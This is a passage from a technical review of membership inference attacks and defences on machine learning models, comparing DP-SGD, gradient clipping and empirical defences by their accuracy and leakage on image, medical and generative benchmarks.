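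| | Purchase100 | Texas100 | Location30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 20,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Noise multiplier | 1.7 | 1.44 | 2.91 |
| Test accuracy, undefended | 80.9% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Test accuracy, DP-SGD | 54.1% | 39.5% | 28.0% |

The results for Purchase100 and Texas100 are close to those of Tang and colleagues. Because Location30, a set of location records, is small, its model needed the most noise even with a quarter as many passes over the data, and it lost half of its accuracy.

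On Purchase100, Chen and Pattabiraman also tried other clipping norms and noise levels. The 0.36% in the last row is the average across all three datasets.

| Clipping norm | Noise multiplier | ε | Accuracy lost, in points | Members identified at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0 | no guarantee | 0 | 14.37% |
| 10 | 0 | no guarantee | under 1 | 3.86% |
| 1 | 0 | no guarantee | 8.2 | 0.67% |
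| 1 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 13.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 4 | 26.8 | 0.36% |

Clipping gradients to a norm of 10 removed about three quarters of the attack's success above chance, with almost no loss of accuracy. Clipping to a norm of 1 removed 96% of it but lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Adding enough noise for ε = 4 lowered accuracy by another 18.6 points, although hardly any measured leakage remained by then.

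A developer concerned only with these nine attacks would therefore do better to clip without adding noise. But clipping alone is only an empirical defence. The lenient setting also protected non-members less well. Chen and Pattabiraman measured the share of non-members an attacker could rule out while wrongly ruling out only 0.1% of members. Clipping at 10 still left this at 9.36%, down from 14.62%.

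### DPMLBench and the improved variants

Clipping without noise also did well in *DPMLBench* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a larger benchmark that tested twelve private training algorithms on four networks and four image datasets. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 followed by attack AUC.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
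| SimpleCNN | 0.17 million | 69.2% / 0.78 | 58.0% / 0.52 | 58.2% / 0.52 |
| ResNet | 0.26 million | 69.7% / 0.65 | 57.4% / 0.54 | 53.8% / 0.51 |
| InceptionNet | 1.97 million | 83.7% / 0.71 | 72.8% / 0.58 | 58.0% / 0.51 |
| VGG | 128.8 million | 71.4% / 0.78 | 67.7% / 0.59 | 10.4% / 0.50 |

The noise reduces accuracy more in larger networks. It did not lower the smallest network's accuracy any further than clipping already had, but it lowered InceptionNet's by 15 points and left VGG no better than guessing among ten classes. Differences of a few points mean little here. The ResNet, for example, was more accurate with clipping and slight noise (65.9% at ε = 1,000) than with clipping alone, which suggests that other training settings also affected accuracy.

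The low AUCs come from a fairly weak test. Wei and colleagues attribute one variant's good protection partly to a mismatch between its posteriors and those of the attacker's shadow models, which an adaptive attack would have avoided.

Ten of the other eleven algorithms try to reduce DP-SGD's loss of accuracy on images by changing the data, the network, the training or the way models are combined, and the eleventh changes the loss function. The next table compares plain DP-SGD with the most accurate of them at ε = 4. Wei and colleagues label their figures "utility loss", which they define as the share of accuracy lost, but the figures match error rates. For example, they list 35.2 for VGG at ε = 1,000, where another of their tables gives an accuracy of 64.7%. The private accuracies below are therefore 100 minus the published figures.

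| Network | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 4 | Best variant, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 69.5% | 51.2% | 54.6% (TanhAct) |
| ResNet | 66.6% | 50.4% | 53.3% (GEP) |
| VGG | 73.0% | 10.3% | 46.3% (RGP) |

On the two small networks, the best variant recovered less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. TanhAct only replaces the activation function with one whose output stays between −1 and 1. GEP uses public images to find a smaller set of directions for the noisy gradients, so its gain depends on having them.

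RGP recovered more than half of VGG's accuracy loss by training through much smaller sets of parameters, which need less noise. This also discards information, which lowers accuracy once the noise is low. At ε = 1,000, the ResNet reached 61.3% accuracy with plain DP-SGD but only 33.4% with RGP.

Wei and colleagues found that methods based on synthetic data or on combinations of models resisted attacks best. On CIFAR-10, this resistance is little reason to use them, because the ResNet trained with PATE's noisy votes reached only 14.0% accuracy at ε = 4 and so had learned little that an attack could reveal.

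### The best results on standard images

Tuning ordinary DP-SGD has improved accuracy more than most of these variants have. Mokhtari and colleagues recount that De and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 validation accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7% in 2022 by using group normalisation, larger batches, rescaled weights and several altered copies of each image, and by averaging the parameters over training. The altered copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the program averages their gradients before clipping, so each image still contributes no more than the clipping norm.

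The table compares private models on CIFAR-10 and related datasets. "Pretrained" means that researchers first trained the network without privacy on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million everyday photographs, and used DP-SGD or a related method only for the final training on the private images.

| Dataset | Starting point | ε | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | from scratch | 1 | 56.4% | De and colleagues |
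| CIFAR-10 | from scratch | 8 | 81.4% | De and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 1 | 94.7% | Mokhtari and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 8 | 97.1% | Hudişteanu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 8 | 83.6% | Hudişteanu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | from scratch | 8 | 32.4% | De and colleagues |
| ImageNet | from scratch | 8 | 38.1% | Hudişteanu and colleagues |

The 2025 figures come from *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025). Its optimiser clips gradients and adds noise as DP-SGD does, but then updates only the parameters with the largest noisy gradients and saves the rest of the gradient for later steps. For models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than with DP-SGD at ε = 4 to 8, and two points lower at ε = 2.

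De and colleagues no longer hold the record for training on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Mokhtari and colleagues attribute it to a method that first trains the network on randomly generated patterns, which contain no one's data. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports a further record, achieved by creating private synthetic embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise images) and training a small two-layer network on them.

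A method in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* reached 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with De and colleagues' 56.4%, but it protects only the images and not their labels. The label is often the sensitive part, for instance when it is a diagnosis. Wei and colleagues found that algorithms that protect only the labels lose little accuracy but are much easier to attack, as one would expect when the record itself has no protection.

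Training on ImageNet from scratch with DP-SGD remains very hard. The best result that Hudişteanu and colleagues cite is 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8, about half that of a moderately sized non-private network. Pretraining closes most of that gap too. De and colleagues reached 86.7% at ε = 8 by fine-tuning a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images. This was about four points below the best non-private result at the time.

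Pretraining also changes how a network's size affects the accuracy lost to DP-SGD. Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of the same network on CIFAR-100. Compared with ordinary training, DP-SGD lowered their accuracy by 13, 9 and 7 points respectively. A large pretrained network already has useful features, so it probably needs to learn less from the noisy gradients.

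These results take a lot of computation. Clipping requires a separate gradient for every record, which uses more time and memory than the single combined gradient of ordinary training. On ImageNet, De and colleagues' method ran for four days on 32 high-end processors. DP-MicroAdam needed 8.5 days on eight, about half as many processor-days. Mokhtari and colleagues had the computing resources for only four or eight altered copies of each medical image, instead of the 16 that De and colleagues recommend.

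### Medical images

CIFAR-10 is a poor test of how much accuracy DP-SGD loses when the model has been pretrained. Mokhtari and colleagues report that a network trained on web images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without seeing any of its training images. That network has an ε of 0 with respect to the CIFAR-10 training set, so a private model that does nearly as well hasn't necessarily learned much from the private data.

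The same network did no better than guessing on EyePACS, a set of eye photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic damage. EyePACS has 35,126 training images and an obvious reason to keep them private, so it is closer to the cases where a developer would want DP-SGD. The next table gives the AUC of the classifier, not of an attack, and measures how well the classifier ranks cases by severity.

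| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on fixed image features, no pretraining | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Wide ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

For the pretrained network, DP-SGD lowers AUC by less than three points at ε = 8 and by another eleven at ε = 1. This comparison also understates the loss relative to the best non-private model. Mokhtari and colleagues list a best known AUC of 95.1% for ordinary training, so a hospital choosing between the best available models would lose about 14 points by using DP-SGD at ε = 8.

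Several of the adjustments that helped on CIFAR-10 made no difference on EyePACS, a set of eye images, or made results slightly worse. Larger batches usually helped on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays six times the size of EyePACS, but not on EyePACS itself. With a fixed number of passes over the data, larger batches mean fewer training steps, and a small dataset already allows fewer steps than a large one.

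The ε in these tests also applies to each image rather than each patient. CheXpert has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, and with an ε of 1 per image, a patient with four X-rays has an ε of about 4.

### Language models and image generators

Large language models are hard to train with DP-SGD because of their size and the computation required. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was trained with DP from the start, at an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google judged it about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers single sequences, not whole documents or people.

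Recent evidence suggests that DP-SGD withstands a stronger attack on image generators, but it doesn't show how much DP-SGD reduces accuracy. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) describes an attack on diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. The attacker sends noisy copies of an image to the model and uses the noise it predicts to estimate how closely the model would reconstruct the original image and how tightly similar training images cluster around it.

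A generator was trained on 1,000 face photographs from CelebA for 500 passes, once without DP-SGD and once with it at each of ε = 1, 4 and 10. No person appeared among both the members and the non-members, so an attack could not succeed just by recognising a familiar face.

| Training | AUC of the five attacks | Members identified at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 to 0.87 | 10.2% to 22.4% |
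| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.8% to 1.4% |

DIME was the strongest attack on the ordinary model, but against DP-SGD it did no better than the older attacks. At ε = 1, the privacy guarantee alone keeps the last column below about 2.7%. At ε = 4 it allows 55%, and at ε = 10 it sets no useful limit, so the results at ε = 4 and ε = 10 reflect the attacks tested rather than the guarantee.

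Do and Alabi's comparison does not include image quality, which there is reason to suspect suffered badly. Their main face generator has about 35 million parameters. If the private versions were the same size and used a noise multiplier of 1, the noise added at each step would have had a length of about 5,900 times the clipping norm, while all 1,000 photographs together could contribute at most 1,000 times that norm. All five attacks would also fail against a generator that had barely learned to draw faces.

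## DP-SGD tuned for accuracy, tested on the most exposed records

DP-SGD can be a good defence even when its privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then attacked canaries, planted records that stand in for the most exposed real ones. At 88% test accuracy, the attack identified 2.7% of the canaries, compared with 28.5% for the best rival defence. At nearly 92% accuracy, DP-SGD failed too. They did not test early stopping, truncation or stacking, although three of the rivals work in similar ways. Other researchers argue that membership inference is too weak under realistic conditions to justify losing accuracy. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a defence by how well it protects the average record or the least protected one.

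### What an average can hide

Aerni and colleagues criticise the usual tests of empirical defences for three reasons. Researchers average the attack's success over a whole dataset, which hides the risk to the most vulnerable records. They often use attacks that are weak or aren't adapted to the defence. They also compare their defences with badly tuned DP-SGD. None of the five evaluations that Aerni and colleagues re-examined included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

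An absurd defence called "name and shame" illustrates the first complaint. The program outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, so it fully reveals that person's membership and nothing about anyone else's. With 25,000 members, that person is 0.004% of the total, so an attack with an FPR of 0.1% would have a TPR barely above 0.1%. Adding more members makes the program look even safer, although that person is still completely exposed.

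Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They kept 64 as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the rest. With one threshold for all images, LiRA identified about 4% of members at 0.1% FPR. They then gave each image its own threshold, so that the attack wrongly flagged the image as a member in at most 0.1% of the models not trained on it. With these thresholds, LiRA identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

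The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. They included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

### Planting the worst cases

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence they test. Aerni and colleagues' cheaper method goes like this:

1. Choose 500 training images and turn them into canaries suited to the defence. Keep the other 49,500 images in every training set.
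2. Train 64 models with the defence, putting each canary in a random half of them. If the defence has privacy settings, choose the most protective ones that still give at least 88% test accuracy.
3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. Pool the 32,000 guesses and find the share of canaries identified at 0.1% FPR. Half of the guesses concern non-members, so this allows 16 false accusations.

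The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. On undefended models, 500 random images would give a TPR of about 4%. Even the 500 most exposed real images give only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels come close to the 99.9% TPR of the single most exposed image.

Training on one canary must also not help the model fit the others. If all 500 were boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and none would be unusual any more. Random wrong labels have no pattern to learn, so the model can fit them only by memorising each one.

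### Fitting the attack to the defence

HAMP, Chen and Pattabiraman's defence, hides a model's confidence by replacing its output probabilities with random ones. On ordinary images, the standard LiRA attack identified only 2.1% of members. Aerni and colleagues' label-only attack instead checked whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted and mirrored versions of each image, and it identified almost three times as many members.

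The same attack identified 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries, over ten points more than LiRA did. But it only partly undid HAMP's masking. When Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on HAMP's model without the random posteriors, it identified more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack. They expect a more computationally intensive label-only attack to close that gap, so 28.5% probably understates how many canaries an attacker could identify.

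SELENA needed different canaries. Its first stage collects answers for each training record from models that were not trained on it, and Tang and colleagues proved that this stage leaks nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record. But the proof does not cover queries on similar records. Suppose the training data contain a cat labelled "frog" and a nearly identical cat with the right label. When SELENA collects answers for the second cat, it can use models trained on the first. Some of them will answer "frog", and the final model then learns that mistake.

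Mislabelled images on their own gave a TPR of 13.8% against SELENA. When each had a correctly labelled duplicate that could also be in the training data, the TPR rose to 52.7%. This is close to 50% because the leak requires both images to be members, and the duplicate was a member only half the time. In a harsher test, every model trained on copies of the canaries with the same wrong labels, and the attack identified 99.7%.

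Aerni and colleagues found near-duplicates with different labels in CIFAR-10, including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembles another bird. Tang and colleagues had thought such pairs unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found no pair in which both labels were wrong, so the 99.7% figure applies to a less realistic case.

The other two defences departed from ordinary supervised training. Data-free distillation trains a model on the private images, uses it to generate and label synthetic images, then trains a second model on those for release. Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, then adds a simple classifier. Wrong labels have little effect on this method, so Aerni and colleagues used out-of-place ImageNet photographs as canaries. They also let the attacker inspect the network's internal representations, which attackers of the other defences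 could not do.

### The results

The middle column of figures gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR for standard LiRA on ordinary images, and the last column gives it for the adapted attack on canaries.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary members identified | Canaries identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
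| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

On ordinary images, data-free distillation looks safer than DP-SGD at 91% accuracy, and HAMP and RelaxLoss look about as safe as DP-SGD. On the canaries, DP-SGD leaked less than all three. At 88% accuracy, it leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP. At 91%, it leaked less than a fifth as much as either SELENA or data-free distillation, the two defences with similar but slightly higher accuracy.

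The comparison is slightly uneven because RelaxLoss and HAMP used no data augmentation, as their inventors recommend, while DP-SGD used eight altered copies of each image. Augmentation alone is unlikely to explain DP-SGD's lead, because the undefended model used it too and still exposed all of its canaries. The tests cover only CIFAR-10, and other canaries or attacks may work better against DP-SGD.

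### How a worthless guarantee can still protect

Aerni and colleagues applied the techniques De and colleagues had used to make DP-SGD more accurate, then reduced the noise far below the level needed for a useful privacy guarantee. They kept the clipping norm at 1 throughout.

| DP-SGD model | Noise multiplier | Batch size | Passes through the data | ε | Canaries identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
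| 88.3% accuracy | 0.2 | 2,048 | 200 | about 3,600 | 2.7% |
| 91.1% accuracy | 0.00625 | 64 | 16 | about 180 million | 9.5% |
| 91.8% accuracy | 0.003125 | 64 | 25 | about 1.1 billion | 63.2% |

The first two models are more similar than one would expect from their values of ε. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size, and 0.2/2,048 equals 0.00625/64, so the averaged update is equally noisy in both. But one record can make up 1/64 of the average in the second model and only 1/2,048 in the first. In the proof's worst case, the record's contribution would therefore be 32 times as large relative to the noise in the second model, so its ε is far higher. The canaries were probably far from that worst case, since LiRA identified only 9.5% of them.

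Clipping may provide much of the protection, as it did when Chen and Pattabiraman clipped gradients without adding noise. Noise may matter as well. The third model was trained with half as much noise as the second and for nine more passes, and the share of canaries identified rose from 9.5% to 63.2% while accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. Because both settings changed, their effects can't be separated.

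Treating DP-SGD as an empirical defence gives up its privacy guarantee, its only advantage over all the other defences. Aerni and colleagues argue that this is no reason to exclude it, since the others have no guarantee either. A developer can also use the same software for empirical defence and for guaranteed privacy, adding more noise when a guarantee is essential. DP-SGD needed about as much computation as the least demanding alternatives.

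### Why accuracy may require memorisation

Aerni and colleagues suspect that, without public data, no defence can both protect the most exposed records and reach very high accuracy. They cite Vitaly Feldman's 2020 proof that a classifier needs to memorise some training labels to achieve the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data, in which many rare kinds of example each appear only once or a few times.

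Suppose one training image shows an aeroplane without wings, and a similar picture appears in the test set. If no other training image helps the model recognise such a thing as an aeroplane, it has to learn the label from that single example to classify the test picture correctly. Its prediction on the training image will then depend on whether the image was in the training data, and an attacker can detect that dependence. Preventing the model from learning from single examples protects them, but makes it misclassify rare cases.

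This may be why DP-SGD stopped protecting its canaries at close to 92% accuracy, although the proof does not show at what accuracy memorisation becomes necessary on CIFAR-10. Pretraining on public images also changes the problem, since a model can learn about rare cases from data that need no protection.

### What this suggests about the untested defences

RelaxLoss is the defence most similar to early stopping, because both stop a model from driving its training loss to zero. Its failure on canaries therefore suggests that early stopping may fail on them too. But RelaxLoss trains for the full schedule and controls only the average loss of each batch, so the model has many chances to memorise a mislabelled image. Models tend to fit such images late, and early stopping may end training before that happens. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that many of the images that end up vulnerable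 already stand out partway through training. Testing canaries at successive checkpoints would show which effect is larger.

Like top-k truncation, HAMP hides the model's confidence and leaves its predicted label unchanged. HAMP also trains the model to be less confident, so truncation alone should do worse. Truncation would do little to protect a mislabelled record, because the predicted label alone nearly reveals whether the record was in the training data. Suppose a dog is labelled "truck". An undefended model trained on that record has probably memorised the label and will return it. A model with 94% accuracy that wasn't trained on the record would return "truck" less than 1% of the time, because its mistakes, on 6% of images, are spread over nine wrong classes.

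Model stacking is related to SELENA but lacks its main protection, because the component that trained on a record still helps answer queries about it. One possible advantage of stacking is that only one component trains directly on any mislabelled record, so the final model may learn to override that component's prediction.

MIAShield, which leaves out the component that trained on the queried record, is closer to SELENA and may share its weakness. Aerni and colleagues attacked SELENA's first stage. Their attack did no better than chance when they queried a mislabelled image, but far better when they queried the most similar other image in the dataset. An attacker could try the same against MIAShield, which is unlikely to recognise every similar image.

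### The case that the threat is overstated

Najeeb Jebreel, David Sánchez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer reach almost the opposite conclusion in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. They argue that the attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions and so don't justify the accuracy lost to DP-SGD. They add that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in medicine.

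They set four conditions for a convincing attack. The target model must have a generalisation gap of at most ten points and an accuracy within 5% of the best known. When one record in ten is a member, at least 95% of the records the attacker identifies as members must actually be members. The attack must also not require excessive resources. None of the 61 published combinations of attack and dataset met all four conditions. Only 16 met the 95% threshold, and only 12 of the 50 with a known test accuracy targeted a model that was accurate enough.

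This is a fair criticism of the published experiments, but it is weaker evidence that models are safe. The first two conditions are about the models that researchers chose to attack. If a model was badly overfitted, the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a better one. The condition on computation is also strict, because the review rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 in about 29 hours. A determined attacker could do the same for a small model, though not for a very large one.

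The review also describes a paradox. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age and postcode and wants to learn his diagnosis by finding his record in a hospital's training data. If the data cover only part of the population, the matching record could belong to someone else with the same age and postcode. The attacker can rule that out only if the data cover everyone, in which case they already know that the man is a member.

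That argument applies to learning a hidden detail of a record. The review concedes that membership can be sensitive in itself, for instance when everyone in the data has been treated for addiction. This is true even if the data cover a small fraction of such patients. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives a similar warning and notes that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly address membership inference.

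*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) takes a third position, that the risk depends on what the attacker must already know. It holds that detecting membership is not a privacy risk by itself, particularly when the records contain no names. An attacker who needs most of a patient's medical history to run the test has less left to learn. The attack would be much more worrying if a few facts were enough. The paper recommends testing which pieces of information lead a model to reveal each person's membership.

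### How LiRA does against well-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on CIFAR-10 models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, including more augmentation, dropout and a heavier penalty on large weights. Some models also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of members identified at 0.1% FPR by the usual form of LiRA and by whichever form did best.

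| Training | Test accuracy | Usual LiRA | Best LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Stronger remedies | 94.1% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Stronger remedies and pretraining | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Unlike any of the defences Aerni and colleagues tested, these remedies both raised accuracy and reduced leakage. Across 41 configurations, LiRA's success rose with the ratio of test loss to training loss. Models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable, and a developer can calculate the ratio without running an attack.

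LiRA's positive predictions also became less reliable. Jebreel and Sánchez made the attacker set the threshold from shadow models alone, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. Against the pretrained models, an average of 71% of positive predictions were correct when one record in ten was a member, and 49% when one in a hundred was.

They then repeated the experiment 12 times with different random seeds, counting an image as vulnerable in a run if LiRA identified it in at least one model. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 of them (7.6%) in all 12. Some disagreement is expected under such a lenient definition, but a stricter one did not improve agreement. When an image counted as vulnerable only if LiRA identified it in at least half of the models trained on it, with no false alarms, no image was vulnerable in all 12 runs.

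Part of this instability comes from the threshold, which varied a lot between runs at such a low FPR. The ranking of images from least to most vulnerable was much steadier, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between runs. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore recommend using LiRA to rank records rather than to identify a definite set of vulnerable ones. They also acknowledge that instability between training runs does not mean that a particular released model is safe. If a hospital releases a model that exposes a patient, that patient is still exposed even if another training run would have exposed someone else instead.

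### How reliable the measurements are

Common tests exaggerate leakage when they draw every shadow model's training data from one limited pool. Jälkö and colleagues found that they also exaggerate it when researchers combine the scores of many records and apply a single threshold. With an overall FPR of 1%, the attack can wrongly flag some records almost never and others far more often. In their tests, combining the scores made average vulnerability look higher than it was.

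The paper's correction for pooling rescales each record's scores so that non-member scores have the same average and spread for every record. With only 64 shadow models, it gave results close to those from 4,096 models with a separate threshold for each record.

Both problems could affect the canary results. Aerni and colleagues combined the canaries' scores, so individual canaries may have had different false positive rates. The limited pool probably matters less. In their test, keeping the other images the same in every model made almost no difference to LiRA's strength. This suggests most of the variation between their models came from random training choices rather than from the selection of images, which is the only source of variation the bias affects.

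Although their corrections lower average estimates, Jälkö and colleagues agree with Aerni and colleagues that an evaluation should focus on the most vulnerable records rather than on averages.

### The answer from the worst cases

Jebreel and Sánchez's pretrained models leaked little on average. Data-free distillation also leaked little on average, yet it exposed most of its canaries. Nobody planted canaries in the pretrained models, so they may or may not have a similar problem.

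Accusations of membership can be reliable even when members are rare. For the most exposed CIFAR-10 image, LiRA had a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 0.1%. If the image had a 1% prior chance of being a member, an accusation would be correct 91% of the time. These rates were measured on undefended models, however, and stronger remedies against overfitting might have protected the image.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring the risk to each patient in a range of medical datasets. Attacks achieved near-perfect success on some patients even where the overall result was close to random guessing. Larger models exposed more patients in this way. Risk was disproportionately high for underrepresented groups, defined by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol.

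An attacker needs access to the model, a record of the person and computers to run similar models of their own, according to Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, in *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The access might come through a hospital network and the record from a data breach. The record may look harmless. In one example, the attacker has a blood test that does not reveal any disease. If they can show that it was used to train a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, the patient probably has or had cancer. An insurer with this information could charge the patient more without explaining why.

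The team recommends measuring the risk to each patient before releasing a model, controlling access to it, and training with differential privacy. Mokhtari and colleagues' classifier of eye photographs became much worse at ε = 1, so Kaissis's statement in TUM's press release that differential privacy does not affect the model's calculations is too optimistic. DP-SGD with much less noise might protect the most exposed patients with a smaller loss of performance, as it did on CIFAR-10, but Aerni and colleagues did not test it on medical data.
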